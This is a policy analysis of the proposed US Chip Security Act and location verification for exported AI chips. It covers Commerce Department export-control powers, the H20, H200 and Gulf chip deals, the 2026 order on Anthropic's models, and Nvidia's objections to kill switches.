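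Combining the bills helps the Chip Security Act by giving senators who care mainly about sales or equipment a reason to defend the whole package. But it also ties the act to more contentious measures, including one that the Dutch government opposes on behalf of the equipment maker ASML. The act is probably the easiest of the three bills to defend separately, because it doesn't ban any sales or place demands on an ally.

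The package then stalled in July, when Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill for reasons unrelated to chips. In September, Schumer and Warren demanded votes on chip legislation, although their party had blocked the bill that contained it. They could fairly argue that Republicans, who controlled the Senate's schedule, could have brought up the chip bills separately. But that would have used scarce floor time just before an election, and organized industry opposition made passage by unanimous consent unlikely.

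### Resistance outside the vote count

Industry groups focused their lobbying on the leaders who would decide what went into the defense bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, joined other groups in a September 3 letter urging those leaders to leave out the Chip Security Act. The groups only had to persuade a few negotiators that the provision was not worth the trouble, rather than persuade a majority to vote against it.

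Another argument was about procedure. Tiahrt (2026), in the November 17 column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to keep measures that could harm the AI chip industry out of the defense bill. This objection has some merit, because members would vote on the whole bill and could not reject the chip measures alone. But Congress uses defense bills this way every year, and the Chip Security Act has at least had a public markup and a recorded committee vote, which is more scrutiny than some additions receive.

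The administration's position was less clear. It gave Huizenga technical help with the bill before the March vote. In July it still had no public position on the three measures, and in September a White House spokesman responded to Democratic criticism by praising the existing controls. On November 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

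Bessent's remark was about chip restrictions in general, so reading it as a veto threat against location checks would be a stretch. Still, it gave Republican leaders little reason to act first. A committee chair who suspects that the president dislikes a bill can wait, which spares members from having to vote against it.

### The position in December 2026

Pressure to act grew in November, after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that there was a "developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By then, lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from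 renting Nvidia-powered computing abroad.

Johnson's comment was about the general aim, but it mattered because the Speaker influences both the House schedule and the final defense negotiations. Mollenkamp (2026) noted in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that control of Congress changes hands in January. Bills that haven't become law by then expire, along with their committee votes.

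Mollenkamp's description of the proposed Senate package also suggests that the bill now requires security mechanisms that would allow verification if chips were diverted to countries of concern. That would be closer to Huizenga's June 2026 text than to the strict location requirement Cotton introduced in 2025. If the description is right, the two chambers had less to negotiate over than Cotton's original bill would imply.

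Cotton's bill had been pending in Tim Scott's Banking Committee since May 2025. Scott's endorsement on December 3, the first from the Banking chair according to Political Wire, removed what was probably the most important remaining obstacle. It came the same day the committee questioned Huang.

Faisal, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, writes that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures, and that the defense text could appear within days. Faisal adds that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which again suggests that the flexible version survived.

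The next day, Mast and Moolenaar called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026).

The president could still object, but a defense bill is awkward to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. That is a little too confident, since Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode the veto within days. The more realistic risk is that the White House asks negotiators to remove or weaken a provision before the final text appears, as happened with the GAIN AI Act.

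In the same Marketplace report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. His estimate was for the group of bills, not the Chip Security Act specifically. The reported agreement among leaders would justify somewhat better odds for that act, which has drawn less opposition in committee than the AI Overwatch Act.

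As of December 4, though, neither chamber had voted on a final defense bill containing the measure. If negotiators drop it, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January and start again in committee. The Senate Banking Committee might be more receptive then if Democrats take control of the Senate, because Warren, already a cosponsor, would be in line to chair the committee.

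## Could the Commerce Department impose a mandate without Congress?

The Commerce Department could probably impose a mandate on any chip that needs an export license. If negotiators drop the Chip Security Act from the defense bill, Commerce could still refuse to license advanced chips that lack location verification, and a chipmaker would have few ways to fight this in court. Commerce could not order Nvidia to put the feature in chips sold inside the United States, and it could cover exports to many friendly countries only by widening its license requirements. Commerce has considered chip features since at least October 2023, but by early December 2026 it had not required any.

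### Conditions, exceptions and country rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, set out in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). It grants no general power over how companies design their products.

Commerce's most direct tool is the license condition, which the Act lets it impose on both American and foreign parties to a license. It could require Nvidia to ship GPUs with firmware that answers pings and require the buyer to keep that firmware running. Legally, this would not be an order to redesign the chip, because a company that refused could still make it and sell it at home. The commercial effect might be similar, though, since a designer that has to write the firmware for exported GPUs would probably install it on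 all of them.

Commerce can also create exceptions to its license requirements. It could let GPUs with approved location verification go to a particular region without a license, while still requiring one for GPUs without it. This would be politically easier than adding a new condition, since it would benefit exporters without taking away anyone's existing permission.

License conditions and exceptions work only where exporters need a license. Commerce can extend the license requirement to more countries by changing its regulations, but it has found this step the hardest to sustain.

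Several less prominent powers would help. Commerce may require "measures for compliance", demand information, and check goods after shipment. Where feasible, it may also require "identification of items" to make enforcement easier. A chip's signed reply would serve that purpose, though Congress presumably had labels and serial numbers in mind. The Act treats any certification to Commerce as continuing in effect, so a company that had certified its chips' location would have to report promptly if it learned they had moved.

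### Where a lawsuit could succeed

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments, and defend the final rule in court if someone challenges it as arbitrary. Congress exempted export controls from these requirements, except in penalty cases. The President must notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees of proposed changes to the regulations and explain them, but neither committee can veto them.

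A company could still bring a constitutional claim, contest a fine, or argue that Commerce had exceeded the statute. That last argument would be strongest against a rule that involves no exports, such as a feature requirement for chips sold to a data center in Texas. An order to update GPUs that a foreign data center already owns would also be vulnerable, because no export, reexport or transfer occurs when a chip stays with the same user for the same purpose. Commerce would need to rely on the original license or on its catch-all power to take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act. A court might read that power narrowly, as a federal appeals court did with another agency's residual powers in 2005 when it struck down the broadcast flag, a copy-protection feature for televisions.

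The Act's statement of policy gives chipmakers further arguments against a mandate. It calls for controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and only to the extent necessary, and it describes unilateral controls on widely available goods as generally less effective. These are good lobbying points, but without ordinary judicial review it would be hard to win a lawsuit with them.

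### From a question to a recommendation

In its October 2023 rule on advanced chips, BIS asked for comments on technical features that could qualify chips and computers for an exemption from the controls that would otherwise cover them. The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gave commenters until January 17, 2024.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, replied that day with a "cautionary note". It argued that the main cost would be lost sales, because foreign customers would worry about privacy and about the US government monitoring how they used the chips. It also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way when companies ship more than a trillion a year, but BIS had asked only about advanced chips and the computers that contain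 them, a tiny fraction of that total. The worry about lost sales is more serious, and an exemption would not fully remove it if customers distrusted the feature itself.

The association also complained about a license exception that the 2023 rule created for some less powerful chips. Exporters had to notify BIS and wait for a response, which the association said was effectively a new license requirement. An exception offered as an incentive for location verification would have the same problem if BIS still reviewed each sale.

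The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rewarded security on a much larger scale. It made exceptions to its license requirements for companies and destinations that accepted security measures (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Commerce could have added a chip feature to those measures later. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of it, and promised a replacement "in the future" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

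The Trump administration took up location verification two months later in its AI Action Plan. The plan recommends that Commerce, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council work with industry to explore using location verification features to ensure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. This is close to the test in the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act.

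The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* calls the recommendation an explicit direction and reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, confirmed that work on it was under way. But the recommendation is only to explore location verification, so it sets no deadline for a decision and requires nothing of companies. The plan is good evidence that the White House did not object to location verification in principle, but weak evidence that it wanted a mandate.

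### Rules and guidance in 2026

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, issued after the president allowed them, showed how demanding Commerce's conditions can be. Besides the supply certifications, volume cap and US laboratory tests, the law firm Finnegan lists strict know-your-customer procedures and a certification that the products will not be diverted. Sending chips through an American laboratory is arguably a greater imposition than installing a firmware update. Yet Finnegan's list includes no location check, though the rule was an obvious opportunity to try one.

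Commerce then tried to write a broader rule. On February 26 a White House website listed an "AI Action Plan Implementation" rule as under review. The draft would have restricted AI chip exports to anywhere in the world without US approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Under the tiers described in EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, which carries a Reuters report, foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. For 200,000 or more, the requirements under consideration were foreign investment in US data centers or security guarantees.

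Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, and an official said that all the discussions had been preliminary. The draft would have let Commerce make a chip feature a condition of export licenses for almost every country. Commerce had already withdrawn the Diffusion Rule, so two administrations had drawn up worldwide licensing and neither had put it into operation.

One week later, Cotton and Huizenga wrote to Lutnick asking Commerce to begin "requiring technical anti-diversion solutions for advanced chips" (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). The bill's sponsors evidently believed Commerce already had the authority to do this.

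BIS's next significant step concerned the buyers of chips. On May 31, it issued the guidance confirming that its license requirement applies to Chinese companies even when they operate abroad (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). The requirement dated from November 2023 and had stayed in force despite the pause in enforcing the Diffusion Rule (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). In July, Huizenga complained that the guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep advanced Nvidia Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes (Legis1).

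### What BIS officials have asked for

Senior BIS officials agree that smuggling is a serious problem. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee on February 24, 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling" (IANS, *Hill hearing chip smuggling is going on*, 2026). But in his prepared testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), he asked for more staff, better data analysis and higher fines, and did not mention features in chips. Under current law, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters suggested at the hearing that penalties might start at four times the value.

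Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified on July 14. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) requested staff and money and did not mention chip features. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global, 2026).

These omissions don't prove opposition. Both hearings were about enforcement or its budget, and the administration had given Huizenga technical help with the bill. Still, if BIS wanted location verification, it had two good opportunities to ask for it, four months apart and before the committee handling the bill. BIS would probably tolerate the requirement if Congress imposed it.

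### A small agency

BIS's enforcement unit received $87 million of the agency's budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025. Kessler told Congress that the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger".

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | About $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
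| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Congress may not provide all of this. Peters said that the administration had sought a 123% increase for enforcement in its previous budget, which would have meant about $194 million. The unit has $122 million for fiscal 2026, so Congress appears to have granted roughly a third of the increase.

At the February hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 export control officers were checking how buyers abroad used controlled goods. Kessler's overseas figure of 25 may be higher because it includes other kinds of enforcement staff, or officers who arrived after February.

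Even if the larger number is right, the case for automation is strong. If all 25 officials inspected one site a week, they would make about 1,300 visits a year, spread across every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to AI chips. A ping can check a chip every day without anyone traveling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same connection, describing a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible with the agency's resources.

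But exporters and BIS would have to investigate failed checks. Suppose a million exported chips must each answer a weekly ping, and one in a thousand fails each week for innocent reasons such as maintenance or a network fault, producing 1,000 false alarms a week. If exporters resolved 95% of them, BIS would still receive 50 a week, or 2,600 a year, on top of any genuine cases. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that BIS might be unable to interpret even accurate location data without more context.

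Funding is another obstacle to BIS running the system itself. The Export Control Reform Act forbids it to charge fees for license applications, so it couldn't use them to pay for landmark servers. It would need an appropriation, or it would have to make companies run and pay for the checks as a condition of their licenses. The second option suits BIS better because companies would investigate routine failures and BIS would see only the chips they couldn't account for. The agency would still need enough technical staff to catch false reports. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts to support enforcement.

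### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce showed how quickly it could act on June 12, 2026, when it sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Such a letter tells a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

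According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce later let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce withdrew the controls altogether on June 30.

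Commerce issued the order without a public comment period. Kessler told Congress that the order also had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Lawfare notes that Commerce had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

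The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also questions whether someone who types a prompt and reads the reply has received an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. Legion LegalTech sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court ruled on the merits of its challenge.

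Commerce would have clearer authority over chips, because shipping a GPU abroad is plainly an export and advanced GPUs are already on the control list. It could send Nvidia and AMD letters requiring licenses for destinations that don't need them now, then grant those licenses only for chips with location verification. Because few companies design these chips, a handful of letters could have nearly the same effect as a general rule. But the regulations tie such letters to particular risks, so Commerce would have to connect the requirement to diversion or military use.

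Letters are a poor basis for a lasting mandate, though. Firmware and landmark servers take months to build, and a company would hesitate to invest in them for a requirement that might disappear as fast as the Anthropic order did. The letters are also private, so a chipmaker might not know whether its competitor faced the same terms. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected in July that the administration was increasingly making major policy this way instead of through transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

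## Has deal-making on chip exports helped or hindered a mandate?

So far, deal-making has probably hindered a mandate more than it has helped. The second Trump administration has negotiated over chip exports with chipmakers, Gulf governments and Beijing, and attached security terms to several of the deals. But none of the published terms requires a governance feature in a chip. The deals have also given the president reasons to keep export policy flexible, and a mandate would limit that flexibility.

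### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a 15% share

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 there. Nvidia said it would take $5.5 billion in charges as a result (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The restriction also covered AMD's MI308. Officials worried that the H20's fast connections made it useful for building supercomputers.

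The administration reversed itself three months later. Nvidia announced in mid-July that officials had assured it of licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the change to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H20 controls had been a negotiating chip in talks with China. So the administration traded away a control it had imposed on security grounds for something unrelated to security.

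In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling these chips in China, down from an initial request of 20%. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Such a regulation would have been hard to defend, since the Export Control Reform Act forbids license fees and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Neither side announced any new security condition, and the payment would not have made smuggled chips easier to find.

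### The H200: 25%, collected at customs

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% paid to the United States. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It scores about 15,800 on total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to compare chips, while the H20 scores about 2,400. This measure is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

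On January 13, 2026, BIS released the rule that carried out this decision (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The rule allows case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A separate presidential proclamation the next day imposed the 25% as a tariff on imports of certain advanced chips.

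The rule makes an import tariff workable for chips bound for China by routing them through the United States. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan. Shipments to China from anywhere outside the United States still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). To get the easier review, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and customs can collect the tariff. The government gets its share without formally taxing an export, which makes this approach easier to defend legally than the H20 arrangement.

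The security terms are also stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists safeguards against unauthorized remote access. The bureau says the laboratory tests check "performance and security", but Global Sanctions' *US amends China semiconductor export licensing procedure* (2026) mentions only performance specifications. If Global Sanctions is right, the tests show little more than that the chip is weak enough to sell.

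Several of the other terms protect American customers rather than security. Exporters must support their claims about US supply with auditable data on shipments and demand, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). None of the conditions in these summaries requires the chip to report anything after delivery.

Cost doesn't explain the omission. A 25% tariff on H200s with a declared value of $1 billion would raise $250 million, which is 20 times Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate of the annual cost of landmark servers.

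A better explanation is that location verification would do little for this deal. A check could show that a licensed H200 was still in China, but the worry about a legal sale is who uses the chip there. A military institute could rent it from the approved buyer without moving it. The lack of a location requirement in the deal is therefore only weak evidence that the administration dislikes location checks.

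The H200 sales complicate a later mandate. When no advanced chip may legally be in China, any chip that answers a location check from there is suspicious. Once some H200s are there under license, an investigator must also know which ones are licensed. That requires a register of individual chips, which the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act leaves optional.

### The Gulf agreements

Location verification would fit the Gulf deals much better. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are approved destinations, and the main American fear is that chips sent there will end up in China or serve Chinese companies.

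Trump announced the agreements on a tour of the region in May 2025. The main project in the Emirati plan was a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, and the press reported that the country could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year under the plan. In return, the Emirates promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten their rules against diversion. Nvidia also agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, starting with 18,000 chips.

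These agreements were frameworks, and exporters still needed licenses. On November 19, 2025, Commerce authorized Humain and G42, an Emirati AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish those requirements, which could include anything from an annual inventory to pings.

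| Decision | Payment or investment | Legal form | Published security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | None | Notice to the companies | A license for each sale to China |
| H20 licenses, July–August 2025 | 15% of China revenue | Licenses, with no published rule for the payment | None announced |
| Gulf agreements, May and November 2025 | Emirati investment in US data centers | Government frameworks, then licenses | Security and reporting duties, details unpublished |
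| H200 sales, December 2025–January 2026 | 25% tariff | BIS rule and presidential proclamation | US testing, customer screening, remote-access safeguards, volume cap |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | None | BIS interim final rule | Licenses for more destinations and for some data centers serving Chinese firms |

The Gulf deals are some evidence that bargaining can help a mandate. Officials wanted the sales, critics feared leakage to China, and security terms made the sales easier to defend. A large license for a single buyer in a friendly country would be a good way for Commerce to test location verification before requiring it widely. But confidential terms do little for a general mandate, because Congress can't cite them as a precedent and other buyers can't tell whether they would face the same treatment.

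### Room to bargain with Beijing

A president who wants to trade export controls for concessions has reason to avoid fixed rules. Trump has made such a trade. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, his administration suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended its new controls on rare earths as part of the same truce.

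*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how deal-making affects chip smuggling, based on interviews with six people it describes as high-level. The sources say Trump approved action against suspected diverters in May, August and November 2026, but that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, held it up. At an Oval Office meeting on November 5, Lutnick allegedly warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio disagreed.

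The sources appear to be on the other side of the dispute from Lutnick, so their account warrants some skepticism. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the rest. But Commerce's own announcement of the rule that followed lends the account some support. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and agencies rarely credit their own rules to someone else.

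If the account is accurate, it matters a great deal for the Chip Security Act, because under the June 2026 text, Congress would let the official whom colleagues accuse of stalling on diversion decide how strong the requirement is.

Summits have not always softened policy. BIS filed the new rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent and Rubio, whose agencies helped draft the new controls, sat beside Trump at the talks, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Four days later, Commerce moved to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the center of the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, and six other entities in Southeast Asia. Commerce cited a significant risk of diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed has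 denied wrongdoing.

Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China Money Network wrote that Trump seemed to distinguish between limiting the most sophisticated chips and continuing to sell weaker ones. That position leaves room for a mandate aimed at smuggling, because it includes keeping some chips out of China altogether.

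Still, the scandal is a more likely cause of the November measures than a change in how Trump bargains. Trump had reportedly approved action twice before without result, and Commerce acted only after the matter became public.

### Rules that change faster than chips

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Nvidia was first required to get a license to sell the H20, then expected to receive one, then owed 15% of the proceeds, and finally could apply to sell a chip more than six times as powerful. Designing a new data center chip typically takes years, so a company has little reason to add security hardware for one set of export terms when the next set may reward something else.

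The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) discourages redesigning chips to add governance features, because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. If Nvidia built a new chip for China with location verification in the hardware, that chip wouldn't qualify, but an H200 without the feature would.

Unstable export rules are less of a problem for ping-based verification, which mostly needs new firmware on existing chips. Nvidia could write that firmware in months and use it under several different rules. Instability is a bigger problem for features such as tamper detection, which may require hardware changes.

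The November 2026 rule is another abrupt change, but it could make a mandate easier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two new license requirements:

- Exporters need a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the ultimate recipient or user is a qualifying company with a US headquarters or parent.
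- They also need one, anywhere in the world, if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

The threshold for "significant" is a combined processing performance of 12 million. Each H200 contributes about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. Chips at several sites can be counted together if their operator links the sites to work as one.

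The first requirement gives Commerce a new opportunity to attach license conditions, such as approving a sale to a Malaysian data center only if the chips respond to pings. However, none of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists requires a chip feature. Because American companies are excluded, any condition Commerce added would also not apply to many of the largest buyers, although exporters must still report sales to them.

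The way BIS made the rule will not reassure companies planning long-term investments. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, and BIS is accepting public comments afterward, until January 19, 2027. Operators whose data centers already serve Chinese companies at that scale have 90 days to get a license. In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, so some operators may learn that Commerce now objects to business they thought was lawful. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said 18 months earlier it would stop enforcing.

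### The case for deals, and the case against

Administration officials argue that selling American chips abroad makes other countries rely on American technology. When BIS issued the H200 rule, Kessler said controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump cited domestic benefits, including benefits to jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang says export restrictions could give the Chinese company Huawei a protected market for developing its own chips, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). On this view, a Chinese developer that writes software for Nvidia's chips remains dependent on an American supplier, which gives Washington leverage.

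Much depends on whether China would have slowed its own chip program in return for H200s, which is doubtful. In December 2025, days after Trump announced the H200 decision, the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, said that China was rejecting the chip. Chinese companies may also buy American chips for current needs while Huawei improves, which would bring the United States revenue but little lasting Chinese dependence. Washington's leverage is also limited to refusing future shipments, because without a kill switch it can't disable chips already delivered.

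This argument is compatible with location verification in third countries. If the aim is for Malaysia and the Gulf to build on American chips, a cheap way to show that the chips haven't gone to China makes larger sales easier to approve. But the argument counts against anything that makes customers nervous about American hardware, which is a reason to prefer a narrow check.

Critics reply that a payment doesn't make a sale less risky. A Chinese military laboratory can do the same work with an H200 whether or not the Treasury received 25% of its price. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell powerful chips to China at all. Revenue could also distort enforcement, because a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to want more sales.

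At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the critics focused on trust. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Chairman Tim Scott asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether Nvidia's license applications had accurately described the risk that China's military would get its chips. Huang, Nvidia's CEO, said the company had argued that the military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

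The H200 terms depend heavily on what exporters and buyers certify about themselves, a weakness that Warren's question exposes. A chip feature would give the government some evidence independent of the seller. It could test a company's claim that its chips had stayed in Singapore, though it would not have resolved Warren's concern about military users inside China.

The deals have also increased demand for legislation. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies while lawmakers in both parties were seeking tighter limits. Some members of Congress who distrust the president's bargaining may see the Chip Security Act as the least they can do. If so, deal-making helps a mandate partly by alarming Congress.

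### What the White House wants from the bills

As of December 3, 2026, Trump had not publicly taken a position on the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act or the AI Overwatch Act. His administration helped Representative Bill Huizenga draft the Chip Security Act but opposed the AI Overwatch Act's limits on presidential licensing.

On November 21, Bessent said that the proper chip restrictions were in place. He may have been defending a recent victory, since the Treasury had directed the drafting of the November rule, which had taken effect two days earlier. He also reportedly argued for controls in the Oval Office, so his remark is not good evidence that he opposes them in general. It still suggests that the Treasury saw no urgent need for Congress to add more.

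Trump's support for Huang was much less ambiguous. Huang resigned over the scandal in November, and Trump called into an Nvidia board meeting to argue for his return, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The White House confirmed that the president was "totally involved". CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials spent a weekend planning the return and gave the company assurances. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and Nvidia said it was relying on input from senior officials that this posed no national security risk. Lee's *Trump Applauds NVIDIA’s Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Trump then said publicly that the government had "no reason to believe" otherwise.

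The motive seems to have been economic. PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) notes that Trump has staked the country's growth on AI, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the day of Huang's return. Trump is so invested in Nvidia's success that he will probably listen if the company says a provision would reduce its sales. But he also has to answer the charge that he is protecting Nvidia, and signing a measure against smuggling would be an easy way to do so.

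Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace he expects that sort of exchange, in which Trump gets Huang back and lawmakers get more control over chips. Trump already has Huang back. Lawmakers' best way to get that control is through the defense bill, which Trump wants for other reasons.

The defense bill's timing is awkward for the White House. If the bill keeps to last year's schedule, its final text will appear around the time of the December Group of 20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. The deadline for extending their trade truce is January 10. Beijing has denounced all three chip measures, but some would limit Trump's bargaining more than others. The AI Overwatch Act would take away sales that Trump might want to offer Xi, and the MATCH Act would restrict equipment that China badly wants. The Chip Security Act would still allow licensed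 sales, so Trump could accept it and still offer most of the same concessions.

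## What do chipmakers object to, and how far have they moved?

Chipmakers still oppose a legal duty to track their products, and Trump's interest in Nvidia's success gives the company's objections extra weight. In August 2025, Nvidia defended only optional software that the customer controls, but on November 30, 2026, it made location-checking software mandatory for some foreign customers. It has not endorsed the Chip Security Act.

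### Nvidia's statement of August 2025

David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that a kill switch built into a chip is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who learned to operate it could disable every chip that had it. Nvidia's GPUs also run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so the damage could spread well beyond AI data centers. Reber wrote that the law rightly expects companies to fix vulnerabilities, and that requiring a kill switch would oblige them to create one. Reber's main precedent was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access.

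Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The statement was therefore partly meant to reassure foreign customers, which may explain why it is so absolute.

Reber's statement did not mention location verification or the Chip Security Act, though Tom's Hardware presented it as a rejection of hardware-level tracking as well as kill switches. He came closest to the subject when he discussed "find my phone", which some people cite as a model for chip controls. He replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That left room for location software that customers could refuse.

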